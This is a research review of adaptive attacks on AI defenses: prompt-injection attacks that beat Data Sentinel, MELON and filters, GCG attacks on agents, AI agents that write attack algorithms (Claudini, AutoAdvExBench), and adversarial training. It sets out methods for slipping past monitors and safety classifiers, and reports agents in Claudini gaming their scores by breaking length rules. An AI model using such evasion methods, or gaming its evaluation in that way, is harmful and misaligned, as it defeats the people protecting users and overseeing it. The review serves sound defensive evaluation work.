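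To beat Data Sentinel, a text must pass the key test and still divert the main model. Nasr and colleagues rewarded their reinforcement-learning attacker for both, weighting the key test 1.5 times as heavily. Early attempts all failed, but midway through training a few texts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them. The final text redefined the terms of the model's job so that doing it meant doing the attacker's task, without telling the model to abandon the job. The team tried sentiment classification and spam detection, turning each task into the other. The model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

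MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the user asked who is coming to a meeting and the agent sends an email in both runs, the instruction to send it must have come from the data, since the request in the second run did not ask for an email. MELON then flags the data.

With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. By chance, it found texts that caused the action only in the normal run. When the team gave the attacker the paper and the code, it soon found a general strategy of making the instruction conditional. The text asks for the action when the agent is working on the user's request and for something harmless when the agent is summarising. The two runs then differ, so MELON detects no match, and the attack succeeds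 95% of the time. The defense relied entirely on keeping the summarising request secret, and publishing the paper reveals it. A system could draw a new request for every run, though a condition that names the user's task might still defeat it.

### How much each defense added

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on four models, with and without each added defense. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. It also gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks each system completed when not under attack.

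| Added defense | Attacks that succeed, Gemini | Attacks that succeed, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% | 42% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% | 77% |
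| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% | 61% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% | 66% |

The standard attack text never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so it could not show how much protection any defense added. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. PIGuard cut it to 49% but reduced that performance considerably. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget, for instance several parallel runs per case, would raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. With only 80 cases, a difference of a few points means little. The figures for Protect AI also leave out some attack goals, because the filter wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, so its 81% is not directly comparable with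 the 75% for no defense.

Protect AI and PIGuard roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. PromptGuard had almost no effect on ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as a lightweight way to stop careless or unsophisticated attackers.

### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. A successful attack text earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens submitted. The shortest successful text in each challenge won $200, and anyone could take over that prize by finding a shorter one. First place overall won $8,000. The organisers did not reveal the names of the models or whether a defense was in place.

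Participants beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues could compare them directly with the search attack on 29 cases that both had attempted:

- At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 cases, or 100%. The search attack succeeded on 69% with its 800 queries.
- The best single participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Two others also tried all of them, and the search attack did better than both.

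The gap between 100% and 69% therefore comes largely from the number of attempts. Hundreds of people attempted some cases, while the search attack had one run at each, and its results varied a lot from run to run. A fairer conclusion is that one very good person and one automated search were about equally strong in 2025, and that a crowd of people was stronger than either. The crowd is the relevant comparison for a defender, because anyone can attack a deployed system.

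The contest also produced success rates per submission, which are harder to interpret. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The higher rate probably doesn't mean that PromptGuard helped attackers. The prizes rewarded short texts, so people who had found a working text had reason to submit many shorter versions of it, and the rate partly measures how long they kept trimming. The rates for MELON do suggest that it made attacks harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. People still got through MELON 69 times.

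### Limits of the study

The twelve results do not form a ranking, because they come from four benchmarks that define a successful attack differently. Eight come from AgentDojo, two from HarmBench and one each from two other benchmarks. On HarmBench the model has to give a harmful answer, on Alpaca it has to print a chosen word, and on AgentDojo it has to use a tool. The team counted an AgentDojo attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task, even if it then failed at the user's task, though a user might notice the attack sooner in that case.

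The automated attackers got more feedback than most real ones do. They saw the target's output after every attempt and, against the filters, a confidence score as well. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page may never learn what the agent did with it. But the attacks used little of their budget. The median successful attack took between 13 and 46 queries on Gemini, depending on the defense, and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker who can run a copy of the same product can privately make that many attempts before using the result on a victim.

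Automated attackers also exploit flaws in how they are scored. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a word many times, which makes a language model likely to repeat it too, but this was not evidence about the defense. In the contest, the automatic check on AgentDojo was sometimes wrong, and human judges decided the appeals.

The team also deliberately left out defenses such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside data. On most of the 80 cases, the attack could not have worked against them, though the team noted that such systems suit fewer tasks. The finding that all twelve defenses broke is therefore about defenses that let the model read hostile text and then rely on it, or on another model, to handle that text safely.

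They suggest that researchers who propose a defense first spend some time attacking it by hand, since nobody knows its weak points better. They also ask for code that other people can easily run and prompt, because in 2025 people were still the most reliable attackers.

### An earlier test on agents

Seven months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had reached a similar result with a different method. Its attacks raised the attack success rate above 50% on all eight defenses tested. In this report, "prompt injection" means the same thing as "indirect prompt injection."

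The researchers tested two small agents, built on Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark they had helped to create. In half the cases, the attacker tried to make the agent take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment. In the other half, the attacker tried to make it find private data and send it to them. The eight defenses were a warning in the prompt, marks around the data, repetition of the user's request, paraphrasing, adversarial fine-tuning and three kinds of detector.

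Zhan and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the agent, the defense and the prompts, and fitted GCG to each defense. The attacker adds a string of tokens to the hidden instruction and optimises it until the agent begins to call the attacker's tool. If there is a detector, the string also has to convince the detector that the text is harmless, so the attack minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

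$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}$$

The first loss is low when the agent is likely to call the tool, and the second is low when the detector is likely to answer "harmless". The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When the agent and the detector split text into different tokens, the attack can't score one string for both at once, so it alternates between the two losses. A detector from Protect AI caught 61% of the original injections, but 1% of the optimised ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

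To attack the paraphrasing defense, Zhan and colleagues first computed a string that controls the agent, then a second string that makes the paraphrasing model copy the first one unchanged. For the perplexity filter, they used AutoDAN, a variant of GCG that builds readable text from left to right.

They also measured how fitting the strings to the defense affected the success rate. The table's third column gives the success rate of ordinary GCG strings, which were computed as if there were no defense, and the fourth gives the rate for strings fitted to the defense.

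| Defense | Agent | Ordinary GCG | Fitted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3 | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama 3 | 8% | 54% |

A team that tested paraphrasing on the Llama agent with standard GCG would have reported an attack success rate of 8%. Zhan and colleagues also tried the strings made for each defense on all the others, and in most cases the strings made for a defense worked best against it.

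The researchers point out that their attacks succeeded more often against the defended agents than the 56% for Vicuna and 9% for Llama recorded without defenses. The undefended figures are for plain injections without an optimised string, so the comparison does not show that the defenses did harm. The study has other limits, most of which the researchers list. They attacked each defense only on its own, did not measure how much the defenses disturbed ordinary use, and trained their strings to control only the agent's next step. In the data-theft cases, the attack hardly improved the later step of sending the data out. This helped adversarial fine-tuning, because many attacks on it got the agent to fetch the data but not to send it.

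The two studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The attacks by Zhan and colleagues needed the weights of small, old models. Nasr and colleagues mainly tested large commercial models, with attackers who could see only the outputs. They also broke several of the same kinds of defense: marks around the data, repetition of the user's request and a Protect AI detector.

### How defenses published in 2026 test themselves

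Many newer papers contain a section on adaptive attacks, and the strength of those attacks varies. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes Tool-Guard, a defense against a newer kind of injection in which the attacker tampers with the description of a tool. An agent reads the descriptions of all its tools when it plans, so a hostile sentence in a weather tool's description can lead it to send money with a banking tool, even if it never uses the weather tool.

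Before the agent carries out each action, Tool-Guard checks whether the action fits the user's request and whether its details, such as an account number, came from the user or from earlier results. If an action fails a check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list and has the agent plan again once with each list, so that a hostile description on one list can't influence the use of tools on the other. The checks don't use the tool descriptions, so an attacker who controls only descriptions has much less influence over the results.

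Shi and colleagues tested the defense against two sets of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. They wrote one set by hand to get past the two checks. For the other, they used PAIR and TAP, automated jailbreaking methods that other researchers had developed.

| Attack | Success without the defense | Success with Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original poisoned description | 10.31% | 0.00% |
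| Written to pass the request check | 9.28% | 0.00% |
| Written to pass the details check | 9.28% | 0.00% |
| Written to pass both | 6.19% | 0.00% |
| PAIR | 15.45% | 2.06% |
| TAP | 13.40% | 0.00% |

The low numbers in the last column are weaker evidence for the defense than they seem, because the numbers beside them are low as well. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so PAIR succeeded on about 15 without any defense and 2 with it. The hand-written attacks were weaker than the plain one they were meant to improve. Shi and colleagues suggest that the added justifications diluted the hostile instruction. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models that best resisted this kind of attack before any defense was added. On another part of AgentDojo's input, the 2025 search attack had raised the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 0% to 75%, so a stronger attack than PAIR was available. *IterInject* (2026), a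 paper on optimising injections for agents, also classes PAIR and GCG as methods for attacks typed directly by the user, which it calls a fundamentally different threat model.

None of this shows that Tool-Guard is weak. Its main argument is about what information the checks have access to, and doesn't depend on PAIR. It is still untested whether an attacker who knows the design could write a description that leads to a harmful action which fits the request and uses only details already in the conversation. Shi and colleagues expect that a description explicit enough to steer the agent should be easy to detect. A search that scores descriptions on both steering the agent and avoiding detection, as the attacks on Data Sentinel and on the filters did, would test that expectation.

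Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a serious attack on their own defense, *TriShieldRAG*, and reported that the defense failed. It protects retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. An attacker who can add documents to the searched collection can plant a false answer. TriShieldRAG's three layers screen each new document, rank the retrieved documents by how much the system trusts them, and compare the answers of three language models from different companies.

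The system cut the success rate of a published attack from 79% to 1% on a collection of 2.68 million passages, but that attack took no account of the defense. The team then removed the copy of the question from the start of each planted document and added a plausible title, leaving the false claim unchanged. All 500 documents they tested passed the screening layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defense.

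The other two layers did not make up for the loss of the screening layer because both evaluate the fetched documents as a group. If most of the documents repeat the same lie, it looks well supported in the ranking, and all three models read it and agree. The three models agreed 96% of the time in a setting where the attack almost always succeeded. Mohanty and colleagues had calculated that these two layers would work as long as fewer than half of the fetched documents were planted. But on one collection they measured a limit of about 21%, so one planted document in five was close to it.

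The attacker's effort also matters when the attacker can retrain the model. Companies that publish a model's weights can't stop anyone from training it further on harmful examples, so researchers have proposed defenses meant to make this difficult. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined fifteen of them and found that their developers had usually tested them against a fixed amount of training. They took six defenses and four models and continued the same attack for three passes through the harmful data. In all 72 runs with a defense, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. Any increase counted, however, and the defenses differed. One kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks made the model less capable in general as well as more harmful. On Llama 3.1, at the fastest training rate, the defended models ended almost as harmful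 as the undefended one.

Jain, Hartmann and Li observe in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks for agents still use attacks collected before the test began. In their benchmark of 21 scenarios, a language model attacks over several rounds, adapting to the defender's replies. When they counted only its opening message, the attack succeeded 0% to 1% of the time.

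## AI agents that write the attacks

In the 2025 studies, language models wrote the attack texts, but people designed the searches that guided them. To break an image defense, an attacker has to read the defense's code, find out why ordinary attacks fail, and write a program that gets around the obstacle. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must do this by hand. Since 2023, researchers have given more of this work to AI models.

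### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, a defense presented at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, depends on a secret. The defender picks some pixels, chooses a fixed pattern to paste over them, and shuffles the class labels. The network learns to give the correct label for a plain image and the shuffled label for an image with the pattern. The defense classifies an image $x$ as

$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big), \qquad t(x) = M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z$$

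where $f$ is the network, $M$ is 1 for the pixels that stay and 0 for those the pattern covers, $Z$ is the pattern and $P$ is the shuffle. Suppose the shuffle turns 3 into 8. The defense pastes the pattern onto an image of a 3, the network answers 8, and the defense translates this back to 3. An attacker with the network's weights but not the secret can find changes that fool the network on plain images, but these should fail once the pattern is added.

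Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secret in three stages:

- To find the covered pixels, he changed one pixel at a time and checked whether the defended model's scores moved. A 28-by-28 MNIST digit takes 785 queries.
- To find the shuffle, he tried to turn every digit into every other with a ten-step attack. The network has learned to answer 8 for a 3 with a small alteration, so 8 is the easiest wrong label to reach from 3.
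- To find the pattern, he adjusted a guess by gradient descent until his own copy of the defense gave the same scores as the real one.

Each stage worked perfectly on 100 test models. On the models AI-Guardian's inventors had released, an ordinary attack using the recovered secret produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time at a budget of 0.25. Carlini therefore put the defense's robustness at 8%, compared with a claimed 98%. The inventors acknowledged the break.

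GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, but Carlini chose the target and supplied the ideas. He picked AI-Guardian partly because it was "obviously insecure". The AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with a perturbation budget of 2.0, twice the full range of a pixel value.

The published transcript includes Carlini's false starts. He asked for improvements to the first stage that could not have helped, and he tried to recover the pattern before realising that he needed the shuffle first. Both times GPT-4's code did what he had asked, but the idea was wrong. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in routine code, but it made them in the complicated parts and repeated them after he had corrected them. It also never asked him to clarify an unclear instruction. He had no doubt that he could have written the attack faster himself.

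### Seventy-five defenses and no expert

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could carry out an entire attack on its own. The agent receives a defense's paper and source code, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return versions of the images altered within that budget, using any method. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

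Carlini and colleagues began their search for defenses with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint archive in ten years. Automatic filters narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The team then picked by hand 211 that certainly did, had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 published defenses that had been rewritten to be easy to study, as exercises in a Google course on evaluating robustness.

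The scores come from two versions of the study, from March and July 2025.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

A high score on the exercises is weak evidence that an agent can break real defenses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored nearly the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. The best published score, 37%, predates several generations of stronger models, so it probably understates what agents can do now.

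The March version divides the task into four steps: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and extend it to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these steps on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defenses, respectively. Much of the difficulty was in ordinary software work. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have.

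The remaining failures involved obfuscated gradients, a problem that Athalye and colleagues had solved in 2018. The agents could follow a gradient but never found a way to repair an obfuscated one. In one case, when an agent could not differentiate a step, it made up a gradient that was just the sum of the pixels. Giving the agents the paper that had already broken the defense did not help much. They apparently lacked the skill to apply the known attack to unfamiliar code, which also suggests that they had not simply memorised the answers.

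A success on this benchmark does not prove that a defense is broken, because the team may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings to get it running.

### Claudini: a search for better attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026), by researchers at MATS, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Imperial College London and other institutions, gives an agent a different job. It does not write attack texts or study one defense's code. It writes and improves the algorithm that searches for attack strings against language models. Like GCG, these algorithms look for a suffix $x$ that makes the model produce a chosen target text of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, by minimising

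$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If the model gives the target's two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The loss is 0 when the model is certain to produce the target.

The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of 33 published attacks. In each round it reads the results so far, writes a new algorithm and runs it with a fixed amount of computing. The loop can run without a person, though the researchers stepped in when the agent got stuck or began to cheat. They then tested the algorithms on targets the agent had never seen.

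The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent wrote algorithms that search for a 30-token suffix that makes the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful request safe. It developed them on a single request, and the team tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published attack succeeded on 47.5% of these, while the algorithms from two separate 100-round runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. The agent's algorithms transferred better, reaching a lower loss than the published attacks on the new requests despite a higher loss on the training request.

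The second experiment is a stronger comparison because the team also tuned the 25 best published attacks, running 100 automatic trials for each. The agent developed its algorithms on three other models, trying to force them to produce random sequences of tokens. The team then used these algorithms for prompt injection on Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in data. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the agent's best algorithm made the model print the attacker's word in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned published attack succeeded in 82%.

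Most of the agents' gains came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started with just GCG and internet access. The agents depended on years of human work, although they used it better than earlier researchers had.

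The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude used suffixes longer than the rules allowed and started each search from the previous best answer, which lowered the training loss but did not help on new requests. GPT-5.5 produced a solution that relied on the suffix being long enough to contain the target text, and the team excluded it from its main comparison. Anyone using such a loop to test a defense needs separate test cases and someone to check how the agent got its results.

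*Claudini* proposes that surviving a search of this kind should be the minimum requirement for a new defense. Failing the test would be good evidence against a defense, but passing would be much weaker evidence for it. The algorithms that beat Meta SecAlign were never fitted to it, so in that experiment they served as a stronger standard attack. A defense that masks its gradients could still stop them, just as such defenses stopped PGD. Running the loop directly on a defense, as *Claudini* did with the safeguard model, comes closer to an adaptive attack. But the agent in that experiment could change only the search algorithm, not the goal of the attack, so it could not, for example, have discovered that it was maximising the wrong loss. *AutoRISE* (2026) gives a coding agent more freedom by letting it rewrite the whole program that generates jailbreaks, keeping or undoing each edit according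 to a score.

### What cheaper attacks change

Carlini estimated in 2023 that an expert typically needs a few hours to break a published image defense. In the March 2025 study, language model fees were between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheapest model, broke 13% of the real defenses, so each success cost roughly $4 in fees. That figure excludes the computer it ran on and the researchers' work to get the code running, and the agent mostly broke the easier defenses. Even so, the low fees make it affordable to try many defenses that no expert would bother to attack.

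For prompt injection, *AutoDojo* (2026) automates attacks that adapt to each defense. Its attacks got past four of five defenses that had reduced the success of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to nearly zero on a GPT-4o mini agent. The exception was Progent. Jain and colleagues found that their attacking models almost never succeeded with an opening message but succeeded between 7.9% and 16.8% of the time when they had fifteen rounds. The pooled results of three attacking models included 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best model found alone, but pooling also took three times as many attempts, so part of the gain came from the extra attempts.

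Attacks on the best-protected commercial models remain expensive. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The $14,000 figure covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried. Still, the difference between models is large, so cheap attacks have not made all safeguards equally weak.

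Defenders can use the same tools before release. A company that keeps its weights private has an advantage, because it can run a search like Claudini's on its own model and outsiders cannot. For open models, both sides have the same access.

*CoDeL* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. It trains an agent against attacks that evolve along with it, then tests the agent on AutoDojo without further training. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% for Meta SecAlign. These results come from the paper itself, and nobody else has reported attacking the defense.

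An automated search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *APEX* (2026) proposes another defense for agents, and its team tried AutoDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. The adapted attacks barely outperformed the original ones, so the team left the test out of its reported results because it was too weak to be informative. A less careful team could have presented the low success rate as proof of robustness.

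### More successful attacks, weaker training

Defenders can also train on the attacks they find, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) say is already common in industry. In *PIPETTE*, they tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a stronger agent. They compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two published tools that use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Each tool attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

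He and colleagues retrained the model on each collection and attacked it on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in its training: one set of fixed texts and two searches that revise their text after each attempt. The highest success rate among the three methods was 47.5% for the model trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, which teaches the agent to copy the actions it would take without an attack. They also tested their own tool, PIPETTE. The table gives the worst-case success rate of attacks on each retrained agent.

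| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large. That gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 out of 40, and the others are one or two tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the team chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The safest conclusion is that finding twice as many attacks did not reliably produce a stronger agent.

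He and colleagues think the reason is repetition. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by repeating that trick on every task. Both tools are designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist only a few tricks.

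To measure variety, PIPETTE uses a language model to describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. It condenses these descriptions into a "dictionary" of basic strategies. A second model then scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the dictionary explains a new injection. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on unseen attacks against Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two updates. PIPETTE builds this score into the attacker's reward:

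$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi \cdot (1 - \mathrm{ES})$$

Here $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\mathrm{ES}$ is the explanation score. A successful attack receives 0.1 if the dictionary explains it with a score of 0.9, and 0.8 if the score is 0.2. PIPETTE's dictionary reached about 0.60 on the same unseen attacks.

The agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the hardest to hijack in all four settings. But PIPETTE also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. He and colleagues do not claim that repetition is the only cause, and they have not checked the scoring model against human judgment.

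Imitation training on RL-Hammer's data also cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama completed from 40.21% to 15.46%, so Llama may resist attacks partly because it does less overall. PIPETTE's full training method avoided this loss with Qwen3-4B, which completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 61.86%. The method teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether the data contain instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. It also rewards or penalises individual tokens instead of giving one score for the whole task.

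In searches of about 250 attempts per task, attacks on three models trained with PIPETTE had success rates between 0% and 10%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger search's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. He et al. assume an attacker who knows the defense, but the searches used their standard public prompts, with no instructions about PIPETTE. The searches adapted to the agent's replies but not to the defense's design, and a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks.

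Unlike adversarial training for images, PIPETTE collects all its training attacks from the original model, before any hardening. He et al. acknowledge that a single round cannot find weaknesses that the training creates, and leave repeated rounds to future work. They expect these to be difficult in practice, because an attacker that almost never succeeds against the hardened agent may have too few successes to learn from.

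## Defenses whose claims held: adversarial training, certificates and isolation by design

A few published defenses have kept roughly the robustness originally claimed for them. Adversarial training has lost only a few points of measured accuracy under attack since 2017, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing has a mathematical proof of robustness, though the proof covers only a narrow kind of attack. CaMeL, a system for language-model agents, stops hostile text from choosing the agent's actions, but the agent can do fewer tasks.

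### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues described the training of a robust classifier as two searches, one inside the other:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner search is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$, within the set $S$ of allowed changes, that most increases the loss $L$ for the current weights $\theta$. The outer search adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss, averaged over training images $x$ with labels $y$ from the dataset $D$. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD.

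Adversarial training attacks the current network on each batch of images, then trains it to label the altered images correctly. Each batch gets a new attack against the updated weights, so if the network has learned to resist one kind of change, the attack searches for another. A network trained on a fixed collection of altered images can learn only those images.

The attack used in training also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on the one-step fast gradient sign method with perturbations of up to 8/255, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of changes this attack produces. It did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD. Thermometer encoding and ME-Net probably had the same problem.

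PGD might have been too weak an attack, because the loss has many separate peaks and PGD could stop at a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better points, though they could not rule out rare, isolated higher peaks.

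A robust network also has to be large. A small network trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although it learned the task well when trained on ordinary images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

### What the re-tests found

Athalye and colleagues re-tested adversarial training in 2018, along with the eight other defenses from that year's ICLR conference. At a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the network kept 47% accuracy, in line with the original claim. They judged its gradients sound because their attacks made ordinary progress against it and its inventors had already run checks for all five warning signs. In one of those checks, reported in the original results, images computed on a separately trained copy of the network reduced accuracy to 64.2%, while images computed on the network itself reduced it to 45.8%. An attacker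 with more information should do better, and this one did.

AutoAttack's 44.04% is still the lowest known robust accuracy for that network on RobustBench, so years of stronger attacks have reduced the originally claimed figure by less than two percentage points.

Athalye and colleagues also noted that researchers had found adversarial training difficult at the scale of ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes under other distance measures. The protection also depends on the size of the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply at budgets slightly above that.

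### The current record and how researchers reached it

In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, and the June 2026 paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranks it first. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network with the same basic method as Mądry and colleagues, using ten PGD steps and a loss that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. Most of the improvement since 2018 has come from larger networks and many more training images. The table lists some of the stages, with figures from RobustBench.

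| Year | Extra training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The synthetic images come from generative models trained to imitate CIFAR-10. The quality of the images matters as well as their number. The 2021 and 2023 networks have the same design, but the 2023 network did better with half as many images, which came from a better generator.

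This progress takes a lot of computation. With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training, and the 2024 network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes, on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy on such images. Reaching that level with present methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors used to train large AI models. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that more computing alone will not solve even this small problem.

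RobustBench also records results for these networks with a further defense, MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal values. MeanSparse raised the 2024 record holder's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get a better gradient through the new step then lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network (71.07% without MeanSparse, 68.94% with it) and with the best CIFAR-100 network (42.66% without, 42.25% with).

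### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary images when trained only on such images, but 87.3% after adversarial training. The 2024 record holder reaches 93.68%, close to the 95.2%, but ordinary networks have improved too. *VanillaBench* uses a reference accuracy of 99.44% for CIFAR-10, so the most robust network makes about eleven times as many mistakes on ordinary images as the best ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the most robust network labels 75.22% of ordinary images correctly, against a reference of 92.12%. Differences in network design could explain part of these gaps, but *VanillaBench* still found a substantial loss of accuracy when it compared robust and ordinary networks of the same design.

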